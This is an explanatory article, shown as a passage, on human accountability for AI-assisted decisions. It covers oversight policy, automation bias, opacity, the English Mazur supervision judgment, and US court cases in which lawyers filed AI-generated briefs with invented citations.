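# Human accountability when AI systems work in subordinate roles

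## What it means to place an AI system in a subordinate role

An AI system works in a subordinate role when it drafts, flags, scores or recommends and a person or an institution has the job of deciding. A lawyer files a brief that began as a language model's draft. A doctor signs an insurer's letter after software proposes the answer. A caseworker opens the files that a risk model ranked highest. Each of these workflows includes a sign-off, the act by which a person adopts work or a decision as their own, such as signing a court filing or clicking an approval button.

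Organisations choose this arrangement to get most of the speed of automation while keeping authority and professional responsibility with someone who can lose a licence or a job. Legislators also favour it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of governments' use of algorithms. Canada's rules, for instance, require a person to make the final decision whenever a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Whether such a rule achieves anything depends on what that person can see and change, and on how much time they have.

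### Positions below a human decision-maker

Subordinate roles differ mainly in what they leave for the person to look at. A drafter produces text that the person can read in full before adopting it, though omissions are harder to spot than mistakes. A second reader reviews material that the person also reads, such as a scan, so disagreements become visible and somebody has to settle them. A scorer reduces a case to a number or a category and leaves the person to decide what follows. A recommender also names the action, such as approving a loan, rejecting a claim or interviewing a candidate.

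A screener chooses which cases a person sees. The person decides all of those cases but cannot recover the ones the screener drops, however careful they are. The screener therefore has more influence than its position on an organisation chart suggests. An agent that asks for approval carries out a long task itself and stops at certain points for permission. The person sees a request, perhaps with a log, but little of the many small steps behind it.

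Some AI agents do not stop for human approval. Writers on automation call a person "in the loop" if the system needs their approval to go on to the next step, and "on the loop" if they watch and may intervene. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that neither position guarantees that the person understands the system well enough, or can act fast enough, to intervene when it matters.

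Researchers have tried to place the roles of AI systems on scales. One scale of automation from 2000 has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. A 2025 scale for AI agents has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, object that such scales describe a system and its immediate user but leave out the workplace around them. The user often did not choose how much the system does, and may not benefit from it.

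Their own evidence comes from interviews with 16 workers in the United States: six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work was organised by a scheduling, hiring or similar system. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and took place at work, where participants also demonstrated the software. The doctors described an *assistant* that suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, and overriding it was an ordinary part of the job.

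The bank employees described underwriting software that acted as an *arbiter*. It approved or denied loans, and the staff told customers the decision. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. Two branch managers recalled customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem. The managers judged from experience that the software's decision did not fit these customers, but they had little ability to enter the missing facts or change the result.

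The third role, *manager*, best shows how a formal position can mislead. A recruiting director used a system that only made recommendations. In practice, the recommendation became the starting point, anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team, and choosing another candidate felt "like the decision that needs defending". Lee and colleagues class the system as a manager, even though a professional was formally above it, because the organisation expected people to follow its output and asked for reasons only when they did not. They call the general pattern "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has shifted, partly or wholly, to the AI system.

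Sixteen interviews cannot show how common the pattern is. Each role also coincides almost exactly with one line of work, so the study cannot separate the effects of being an arbiter from the effects of working in a bank, as the paper acknowledges. It does show that the gap between formal position and real authority exists, and that an organisation can create it without changing anyone's job title.

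### The argument for subordination

The case for keeping a person above the system is a good one when its premises hold. Written out, it runs like this:

1. The person knows the work, and can tell a sound output from an unsound one.
2. The person can check this particular output.
3. The person has the power to refuse or change it.
4. The person has the time to do so.
5. The output therefore takes effect only because the person let it, and the person answers for it.

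In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how American law treats such arrangements, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) set nearly the same test. They say it may be legitimate to hold the human responsible if that person has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. They give the example of clinical software that presents information for a physician to weigh. Its makers envisage that the physician keeps the authority to decide, and with it the moral and legal responsibility.

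Most of the difficulty is in the second premise. It does not require the person to understand how the system works internally. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose object-recognition system flags an unarmed man as a threat, for reasons no user could have predicted. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. The check works because the guard can judge the threat without relying on the system.

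Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the opposite case, in which a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours from correlations between pixels that humans cannot see. A clinician therefore cannot verify the tool's findings by looking at the image. A biopsy or a later scan could still verify them, but the added burden may defeat the purpose of the tool.

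The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because people acquire judgement by doing the work. One physician in the interview study said the tools were too opaque to learn from during her training, and she learned to use them only after she had formed her own judgement by other means. An organisation that gives routine drafting or first reading to software may be removing the practice that would have made its juniors competent reviewers.

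The phrase "answers for it" in the conclusion covers accountability, moral responsibility and liability. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for an outcome. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. All three often fall on the same person, but not always. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake even if its directors did nothing blameworthy. A reviewer who carelessly approves a harmful decision can deserve blame without facing a legal claim.

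Moral responsibility has two conditions. The causal condition is that the person contributed to the outcome, either by acting or by failing to prevent something they could have prevented. The epistemic condition is that they understood enough about their actions and the possible consequences. Power and time to refuse bear on the causal condition, while knowledge of the work and the ability to check it bear on the epistemic one. The banker who has to tell a customer that a loan was denied meets neither condition very well, because the denial would have stood without her and she could not see the reasons for it. However, a professional who could have checked but chose not to can be to blame for not knowing.

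Liability follows its own rules. In negligence cases American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, which Htin applies to human review. A party is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. For a reviewer, B is the time and effort that it takes to verify an output. When verification is close to impossible, B grows without limit and the formula finds no breach, however grave the loss. Htin fears that courts will then judge by hindsight: harm occurred, so someone must have been careless. His proposal moves duties away from the reviewer. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, would have to design the reviewing job around what people can do. The developer would face a presumption of negligence after an unexplained harm unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard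 of risk management.

### Automation bias, and what it does to 1,000 cases

Even a reviewer with the knowledge, the power and the time may not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows a bad recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Htin cites a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, in which every participant followed a guide robot that had already malfunctioned instead of taking a clearly marked safe route.

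A related weakness is the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to notice anomalies when they only monitor. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which was lost in 2021. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. The better a system usually performs, the less a person gains from any single check, so some of this inattention is a reasonable response to experience. Workload also contributes; Green said that people who oversee decisions on email accounts are on a tight schedule and "have many cases to review" (University of Michigan, Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

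Suppose an AI system recommends an outcome in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50. One person reviews and signs all 1,000.

| | Reviewer catches 60% of errors | Reviewer catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 15 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 35 |
| Override rate, if the reviewer changes nothing else | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Cases under the reviewer's name | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both reviewers improve on the system working alone, and both sign off on the errors they miss. An organisation can't tell which reviewer it has from the override rate alone, which is the share of AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. A rate of 1.5% could come from a reviewer who misses 35 errors out of 50, or from a perfect reviewer checking a system that made only 15 errors. To tell them apart, someone has to find out independently how many outputs were wrong.

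The table also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. If each reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 19 errors. The more careful reviewer then ends with 39 errors and the other with 54, which is four more than if nobody had checked the outputs.

Actual systems can be much worse than this invented one. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes many of them no longer checked, and began to take money from wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found a 93% error rate in these cases. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud findings were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure the reviewers' effect.

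### Three kinds of opacity

An AI system is opaque to people in or affected by the workflow if they cannot see why it produced an output or what part it played. Müller (2025) explains in *Deep opacity in AI* that someone who asks why a bank refused them credit wants a justification, and would not be satisfied by a causal account of the software. Müller therefore adopts a definition in which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person lacks access to the steps of its justification and cannot survey them. The same system can thus be opaque to the applicant and clear to the engineer.

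One kind of opacity comes from how the model itself works. A neural network learns patterns from data, and the people who trained it may be unable to explain why a given input led to a given output. Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice, where a model has too many parts for anyone to inspect in the time available, from opacity in principle, where no human is able to understand it at all. Large systems that learn from data usually have both. Better research tools may reduce this kind of opacity, but the reviewer cannot.

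Another kind of opacity comes from what a vendor or an employer withholds. Müller calls this "shallow opacity", as when a bank tells a customer that the system has decided, although the bank could find out the reasons. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* likewise separates deliberate corporate or state secrecy from technical illiteracy and from the opacity of the algorithms themselves. Because whoever holds the information can choose to disclose it, this kind of opacity is a poor excuse for the organisation, though it is a good one for an employee from whom the organisation keeps the facts.

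The record of who contributed what can be opaque too. When a person edits and signs a machine's draft, the file holds one text under one name. Without a log, nobody can later tell which sentences the software wrote, what the reviewer changed, or how long the review took. In the invented example, the signatures on the 20 bad cases look exactly like those on the other 980. This kind of opacity damages accountability most directly, because a person asked to explain a decision may be unable to show that they ever made one. It is also the easiest kind to fix, although a detailed log exposes the reviewer as well as the employer to scrutiny.

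### Two objections

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, named the best-known objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technological system.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which the press blamed on "human error". It began with a blockage in a pipe. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with that pipe but had kept the reactor running. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking there was too much water,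 they shut off the emergency pumps.

The operators' actions did make the accident worse, and Elish does not claim they were blameless. She objects that attention stopped at them, when designers, managers and regulators had shaped what they could know and do. She argues that the same thing happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose task was to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

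These accidents were chosen to illustrate a concept, so they do not show how often the wrong party is blamed. They also involve machines that people had to control within minutes or seconds, whereas a lawyer reviewing a draft brief has more time. But office workers can also be blamed for outcomes they had little control over. The argument for subordination justifies holding a reviewer responsible only if its premises are true, but an organisation can name someone as responsible for a decision even when those premises are false.

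Green objects to the policies themselves because most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that the 41 documents expect of them. If that oversight does not work, its main effect is to make a flawed system look acceptable. It gives agencies "a false sense of security" and lets vendors and agencies pass accountability down to the staff who operate the system. Green would instead require agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. An agency could start using the system only after its justification had passed a public, democratic review.

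The strength of Green's point depends on what the agency would otherwise do. If it would use the system anyway, even the weaker reviewer in the invented example is worth having, because they reduce the errors from 50 to 35, provided they do not turn too many correct outputs into errors. If the agency adopted the system because a reviewer would be present, the comparison is with whatever it would have done instead, and human decision-makers working alone also make errors. The point is strongest where an agency would not have run the system without a human signature.

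### What the human is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept much of this. They cite Green's argument and add a military example that fits Elish's. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the navigation system that had confused the crew. But unlike general sceptics of oversight, they deny that "does human oversight work?" is a single question. They write that lawmakers tend to see something that machines do badly, insert a person who does it better, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

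Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a person in the loop may serve. The person may correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, or protect the dignity of the people it affects. They may also be there to bear responsibility, slow the process down, or help users deal with the system. The two less flattering purposes are to show that something has been done about automation and to preserve a job. One person often serves several purposes at once, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop are there mostly for show.

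Each purpose needs its own design. A person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while one who is there to explain decisions needs to understand how the system reached them but doesn't need the power to alter them. The bank employees in the interview study asked for something close to this second role. Designers can also build in friction. Htin describes a sentencing system in which judges would enter their own reasoning before seeing the risk score, so that the score could not anchor them. If the person is there only to absorb blame, as a "liability sponge", then "perhaps their mere powerless presence is enough".

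Stating the human's purpose answers Green only in part, because it does not show that people can fulfil that purpose, and a designer who wants a human there to absorb liability is unlikely to say so. But it does make it possible to collect the evidence Green demands. A deployer that says its reviewer is there to catch errors can plant known errors among the 1,000 cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could reward a well-defended statement of the human's role with lighter scrutiny, and penalize a refusal to give one with fines or a presumption of bad faith in court.

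## Delegating legal work under supervision: the Mazur judgment

Solicitors in England and Wales have delegated work to people who are not solicitors since Victorian times. Clerks, and later paralegals and caseworkers, have drafted documents, started claims and dealt with the courts on a solicitor's behalf. In 2025 and 2026 the courts had to decide whether part of that practice was a crime. Their decision concerned human staff, but it is relevant to AI because it sets out which responsibilities a professional must keep when someone else does the work.

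### An unpaid bill

Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart refused to pay legal fees of more than £50,000 to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The firm hired Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors, a debt recovery specialist, which sued them on its behalf through the courts' online claims system. Peter Middleton, the "Head of Commercial Litigation" at Goldsmith Bowers, signed the particulars of claim, the document that sets out the case against a defendant. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, noticed that he had no practising certificate.

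The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves the "conduct of litigation" to authorised people such as solicitors. Anyone else who carries it on commits an offence and faces up to two years in prison, unless they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were committing one. Middleton had been suspended from practice as a solicitor since 2008. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) let Goldsmith Bowers employ him on condition that Robert Ashall, a solicitor and director there, directly supervised his work. Middleton took instructions, gave advice, drafted and submitted the claim form, and served the later documents. Ashall said they spoke regularly about individual cases and met every month to discuss Middleton's work.

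The SRA told the firm in December 2024 that Middleton had done nothing wrong, but then argued the opposite in the High Court. Mr Justice Sheldon ruled in September 2025 that an unauthorised person may support a solicitor who conducts litigation but may not conduct it themselves, however closely a solicitor supervises them. He did not decide whether Middleton had conducted the litigation or only supported a solicitor who did.

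Vicky Lankester, a lawyer at the firm Brett Wilson, said the ruling appeared to criminalise routine delegation. Law centres, which give free legal help to poorer people, can have five unauthorised caseworkers for each solicitor. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), most of whose members are not authorised to conduct litigation, took up the appeal.

### Performing a task and carrying it on

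On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*. Sir Colin Birss, who wrote the main judgment, split the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation" in two. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim. To "carry on" those tasks means to direct and control them and to be responsible for them. An unauthorised employee may therefore perform any of the tasks for an authorised lawyer. If the lawyer keeps responsibility, the lawyer carries on the conduct of litigation and the employee commits no offence.

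Much of the judgment covers the history of delegation by solicitors. In 1883 the House of Lords held that solicitors could send law stationers to the probate registry in their place, because the law required a solicitor to be responsible for the application but not to deliver it in person. In *Myers v Elman* (1940), a solicitor who was away from his office for weeks at a time had left a lawsuit to an experienced but unqualified clerk. He argued that the clerk's misconduct was not his own, but the Lords made him pay the other side's costs. A solicitor's duty to the court is in this sense non-delegable, meaning that it stays with the solicitor even when someone else does the work. Birss found nothing in the 2007 Act to show that Parliament had meant to end such delegation.

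The parties disagreed most about how closely the lawyer must check the work. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor must approve every claim before it goes out, even if a deadline is about to expire and nobody can reach the solicitor. The SRA instead accepted that in simple debt claims staff could follow detailed flow charts and issue claims that no solicitor had seen, and the Law Society then took the same position.

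CILEX used this concession against them, arguing that if an employee may lawfully issue a claim the solicitor has never heard of, it can only be lawful because the solicitor is still responsible. The court agreed that the Act does not require that degree of prior approval. Some work needs approval beforehand, but for routine work, regular meetings and sampling the files may be enough.

Ashall was responsible for claims that he might never have read. His responsibility came with his position, and the duty to supervise followed from that responsibility. In the argument for subordination, by contrast, a person is responsible for an output because they could check it and let it through.

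Ashall's position was clear to the judges because he said in a witness statement that he had conduct of the case. It did not depend on his signature, since Middleton had signed. The court listed signing a statement of truth, or other documents that the rules let a legal representative sign, among the acts that probably fall outside the reserved activity. Any employee could therefore probably have lawfully provided the signature that drew attention to Middleton.

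### What the supervisor has to do

The court first wrote that an employee could lawfully conduct litigation under a lawyer's supervision "provided" the lawyer put appropriate arrangements in place. The court's summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), has the same wording. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) drew the natural conclusion that without proper supervision both the lawyer and the employee commit a crime.

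The court then revised three paragraphs. The judgment now treats the duty to arrange supervision "as a matter of regulation", separate from the question of whether the employee's work is lawful. A lawyer who supervises badly but remains responsible can therefore expect disciplinary action by the SRA rather than criminal prosecution.

Supervision still matters to the offence. Lady Justice Andrews, who agreed with Birss, wrote that the question is whether the employee is "in truth acting on behalf of" the lawyer. CILEX itself accepted that a solicitor on a year's sabbatical would not be responsible for litigation that staff conducted in the meantime, though one on a week's holiday could be. Since "carry on" still includes direction and control, purely nominal control by the lawyer may not be enough, and the court did not say exactly how much is required.

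The judgment left the details of proper supervision to the regulators. The SRA's *Effective supervision*, updated after the judgment, explains them partly through fictional cases. In one, six paralegals kept using a template for advice on leases after the property developer had changed the terms. Their supervising partner sampled none of their work, the mistake lasted more than five years, and the firm paid a £15,000 fine. In another, a solicitor with a full caseload looked at the work of ten paralegals every few months, which the SRA considers ineffective.

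The SRA's example of good practice is a solicitor who runs a team handling low-value injury claims. The solicitor writes the templates, studies data on the caseload and has the files audited. Staff may summarise a medical expert's report, but the solicitor decides whether the report is adequate and whether it supports the claim. The SRA also advises that when supervisors check a sample of an employee's work, they should include work the employee did not ask them to look at.

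### From a clerk to an AI system

*Mazur* concerned a human subordinate and raised no issues about AI, but its reasoning at first extends quite easily to software because little of it depends on who performs the task. Lord Atkin wrote in *Myers v Elman* that to the court and the other litigants it was "a matter of no moment" whether the solicitor or an agent did the work. If an AI system drafts a claim form and a solicitor checks and files it, the solicitor is plainly carrying on the litigation. Treating the system as a tool, like the website through which Goldsmith Bowers issued its claim, would lead to the same result.

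The historical half of the judgment does not apply to AI. Birss relied on a widespread practice that Parliament knew about and professional rules already governed, but nobody was delegating litigation to language models in 2007. A court that wanted to reach the same result for AI would have to rely only on the meaning of "carry on".

The comparison is weaker when a system chooses the next step in a case. The SRA defended its debt-claim example by arguing that the solicitor's professional judgement was already in the flow chart, which told staff what to do and when to ask for help. An AI agent may decide to file, wait or make an offer for reasons that no solicitor wrote down. If a paralegal did that, the SRA would see grounds for action, because its guidance lists substantive decisions about proceedings and the choice of strategy as signs that an unauthorised person has taken over. The offence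 is also hard to apply to an AI system, because the Act covers only "a person". If the solicitor's control turned out to be nominal, prosecutors would have to look for an offender at the firm or the provider, and *Mazur* gives little guidance on how to do that.

Middleton, by contrast, could have faced prosecution, and his job depended on the SRA's permission and its conditions. A firm can switch off an AI system or change its instructions, and the provider can retrain it. These steps may well prevent the same error, but nobody can discipline the system. The part of the blame that a careless clerk would have borne falls on the solicitor, the provider or no one.

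The SRA says supervision should always include some direct discussion, and it asks staff to flag problems early and say when they need help. If a solicitor asks a language model why it relied on a certain case, it will answer, but the answer is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the draft. The model may also give no warning when it can't handle a particular file.

The SRA does not regard a subordinate's greater expertise as a barrier to supervision. In a fictional scenario, it advised a solicitor with three years' experience that they could manage the supervision of a colleague with 20 years' experience if roles were clear and controls were good. This offers some reassurance to lawyers whose software covers more law than they know, although the comparison is limited because an experienced colleague can teach the solicitor what to look for.

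In other ways, software is easier to supervise than a person. A firm can test it in advance on files for which it knows the right answers, and can log everything it does. But sampling its output takes more work than one might expect. The invented system from the previous section was wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000. A supervisor who checks 20 of its files at random has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding no errors, even if they recognise every error they see. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need to check about 60 files, or about 100 if they recognise only 60% of the errors they see.

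A long record of good work justifies checking a smaller sample of a clerk's work, as the SRA accepts. But an AI provider can replace the model behind a product overnight, and the earlier record then comes from a different system.

### The lawyer as a fuse

Akber Datoo, a Law Society council member and the founder of a legal technology business, fears that lawyers could become fuses, there to fail when the system is under strain but with no control over the current. In Datoo's account, firms are splitting legal work among paralegals, outside suppliers and AI systems, while legal responsibility still falls on one person. If that person does not understand the system, or lacks the time or authority to challenge it, they are approving work they do not control.

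The example closest to *Mazur* is a system that selects the next procedural step, generates the pleading and triggers filing or service, with only nominal review by a lawyer. Datoo asks whether that lawyer is really conducting the litigation or "merely absorbing responsibility for a process driven elsewhere". This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Datoo puts more weight on the fact that someone chose the arrangement. A client who relies on a named professional as the final point of accountability has made "a deliberate allocation of liability", and should be clear that they are asking that person to take the blame if something goes wrong.

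Datoo gives no example of a lawyer to whom this has happened. Datoo mentions court cases over fabricated citations, but these are weak evidence because the lawyers could have looked up the citations and so had the control that a fuse lacks. The argument is stronger for routine, high-volume claims, where the Court of Appeal has accepted that a solicitor need not see each one.

The revised wording of the judgment makes Datoo's worry more serious. When good supervision seemed to be a condition of lawfulness, a firm that kept its solicitor mainly to take the blame risked prosecution. Now, unless the solicitor's control is purely nominal, the arrangement is probably lawful, the solicitor is responsible for all the work, and any penalty comes from the regulator, perhaps after a client has been harmed.

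Datoo wanted the SRA to specify how much review AI-generated work needs, when a lawyer should sign it off and what records to keep. The SRA (2026) published its updated guidance on 12 June, with only a short passage on AI. The SRA says there that firms should consider what effective supervision of AI-assisted work looks like in practice, subject the outputs to appropriate human review and professional judgement, and make sure an authorised individual "retains ultimate responsibility". This restates the principle of *Mazur* without the detail Datoo wanted. None of the six case studies involves AI, though the one about the outdated lease template comes close, because a language model's standard advice would fail in the same way if nobody compared it with the lease. The SRA intends to add more case studies, according to Solicitor News' *SRA updates supervision guidance following Mazur ruling*.

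The regulator addressed the subject again on 17 August in a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). The Law Gazette reported that the regulator had received 42 reports of possible misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, and was investigating problems with supervision and confidentiality as well as inaccurate citations. The total includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, so it is weak evidence of how often lawyers approve AI work without checking it. Today's Conveyancer, covering the notice, quoted the familiar position that individuals remain responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

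### The American rules

The American Bar Association (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind lawyers only in states that adopt them. Rule 5.1 covers supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers assistance from nonlawyers, both employees and outside contractors. Under both rules, a firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance of proper conduct, and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that the people they supervise behave properly. A lawyer is responsible for a subordinate's breach if they ordered it or knowingly ratified it. Managers and direct supervisors are also responsible if they knew of the breach in time to avoid or reduce the harm and did nothing.

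The English rules are stricter than the American ones, which focus on what the supervisor knew and how hard they tried. Under the SRA's code, a solicitor remains accountable for work carried out through the people they supervise, whether or not they knew of the mistake. If the American provision on particular breaches were applied directly to an AI system, it would seldom apply to the lawyers who rely on the system most blindly, because a lawyer who never reads a draft does not know what is wrong with it.

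Formal Opinion 512, which the ABA's ethics committee issued in July 2024, applies the two supervision rules mainly to the people who use generative AI tools. Managers must set clear policies on permitted uses, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts, including training, to ensure that lawyers and staff meet their professional obligations when they use AI. For tools from outside companies, the committee draws on its earlier advice about outsourcing, such as checking a provider's credentials and security. The committee treats AI as a product that people use or a service that a firm buys, so it does not have to decide whether software can be a "nonlawyer".

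The lawyer who never reads the draft risks breaching a different rule, the duty of competence. The committee expects lawyers to understand reasonably well what a tool can and cannot do, and to check its output as much as the tool and task require. In its example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries, they need not read all the others, but they remain fully responsible for the work.

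That is close to what the Court of Appeal allows a solicitor to do with a clerk's routine files. The test is informative only if the remaining contracts resemble those in the smaller set. A clerk who finds an unfamiliar clause can stop and ask, but an AI summary may leave it out without any sign of the omission.

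## Court filings with invented citations

In hundreds of American cases, lawyers have signed and filed citations to decisions that do not exist, usually after relying on a tool or a colleague to get them right. These should be among the easiest AI errors to catch, because the lawyer can read the whole draft, knows how to look up a decision, and can delete any that can't be found. A deadline may leave little time, but the other premises of the argument for subordination are true here.

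### *Mata v. Avianca* and the duty that comes with signing

The first case to attract wide attention was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer at a small New York firm, used ChatGPT to research a response to the airline's motion to dismiss. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document, but LoDuca did not check the cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, records at least six invented decisions. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, puts the number at seven. One of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", listed a real judge on its fictional panel.

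When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, Schwartz and LoDuca stood by them and filed purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a total of $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, relying heavily on their conduct after the cases were questioned.

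Castel relied mainly on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer must sign every pleading and motion. By presenting it to the court, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, existing law supports its legal arguments, or there is a non-frivolous argument for changing that law. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel's statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" A court may sanction any lawyer, firm or party responsible for a breach, and a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' breaches. The penalty may not exceed what is needed to deter a repetition. Federal courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process.

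The signer certifies their own inquiry, so it does not matter who or what produced the draft. LoDuca was responsible because of his signature, whereas in *Mazur*, Robert Ashall's position in the firm made him responsible for claims he had not signed and perhaps had not read.

### Twenty-one errors in a reply brief

Rule 11 applies in the federal trial courts. The federal appeals courts can sanction lawyers for the same conduct under their inherent power and under their own rule, which allows discipline for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, relied on both in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026.

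A trial judge ordered the lawyer Shawn Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of their opponents' fees for suing without investigating the client's claims, and Jaffer appealed. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the firm, was the only person to sign the reply brief in his appeal. The appeal judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in the brief.

Most of the cases the brief cited were real, but it attributed to them sentences that their judges never wrote, and it said one decision had reversed a sanction that the court had affirmed. It also misstated what had happened in the lawsuit, claiming that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion on Jaffer when the lender had, and quoting a concession that the lender had not made. Elrod wrote that false quotations from real cases are now more common than invented cases, and harder to recognise.

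The court ordered Hersh to explain herself. She replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges did not find this credible and sent further questions. She then named six sources. Four were free case-law websites, and the judges found none of the quotations in the relevant summaries there. The other two were products that use generative AI. When asked directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

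The court concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief, that she had checked none of it, and that she had probably used AI for her first explanation as well. It fined her $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

Courts care so much about candour partly because a signed brief doesn't show how it was written. The three judges had to search several databases to test Hersh's account, when a truthful one would have taken a paragraph. But lighter sanctions for honesty mainly discourage cover-ups. A lawyer who never checks citations can still get them by confessing as soon as the errors are caught.

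In June 2025, a magistrate judge in another case had already found that Hersh acted recklessly. He imposed no fine and wrote that he trusted she had learned the importance of diligence and candour. As managing attorney, she declared in that case that the firm had taken steps to reinforce both. The brief with the 21 errors reached the Fifth Circuit about three months later.

### A tool made for lawyers

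Steven Howe had practised law for 40 years without being disciplined when a court appointed him, at public expense, to represent John Farris, who was appealing against his sentence for drug trafficking. Judges became suspicious of Howe's main brief because its file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI platform of Westlaw, one of the two dominant legal research services in the United States.

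In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit described how the errors reached it. Howe told a staff member to upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. He then worked in that file for six hours, and did the same for the reply brief. The briefs contained three quotations that appear in no legal source. They also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when it had upheld it. In another case, they claimed, the court had sided with a defendant for lack of evidence that he supervised anyone, but that defendant had admitted doing so.

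Howe's six-hour review was substantial, but he spent it adding to the draft. A quick search would have confirmed that both cases existed, so he had to read them to find the errors. He had apparently come to think of that reading as already done, which is automation bias even though he was working hard.

Unlike Hersh, Howe admitted everything in his first response, and the judges thanked him for it. They still removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. That looks at least as severe as Hersh's $2,500 penalty, so courts don't consistently give lighter penalties for honesty. Farris suffered too, since a new lawyer had to start his appeal again with new briefs.

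The judges warned that the risk remains even when "trusted legal technology providers" sponsor a tool. They cited tests from 2024 in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading specialist legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Those tools have changed a good deal since, so the kinds of error are more useful to know than the rates. According to the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), which draws on the same study, the newer tools typically misinterpreted what a court had decided or treated a losing party's argument as the ruling.

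A specialist tool can also mislead its user about how much checking has been done. In *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Brinsa describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose firm admitted that eight filings cited nonexistent cases. She said she believed that her AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself, but neither was true.

### Drafts from people who could not sign

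The Ninth Circuit's case began with an asylum claim. Sethi Law Group, a California immigration firm, employed unlicensed law graduates to write its briefs. An attorney prepared the facts, and the graduates found the cases and wrote the legal arguments. The firm said it prohibited AI and required the graduates to check their own citations.

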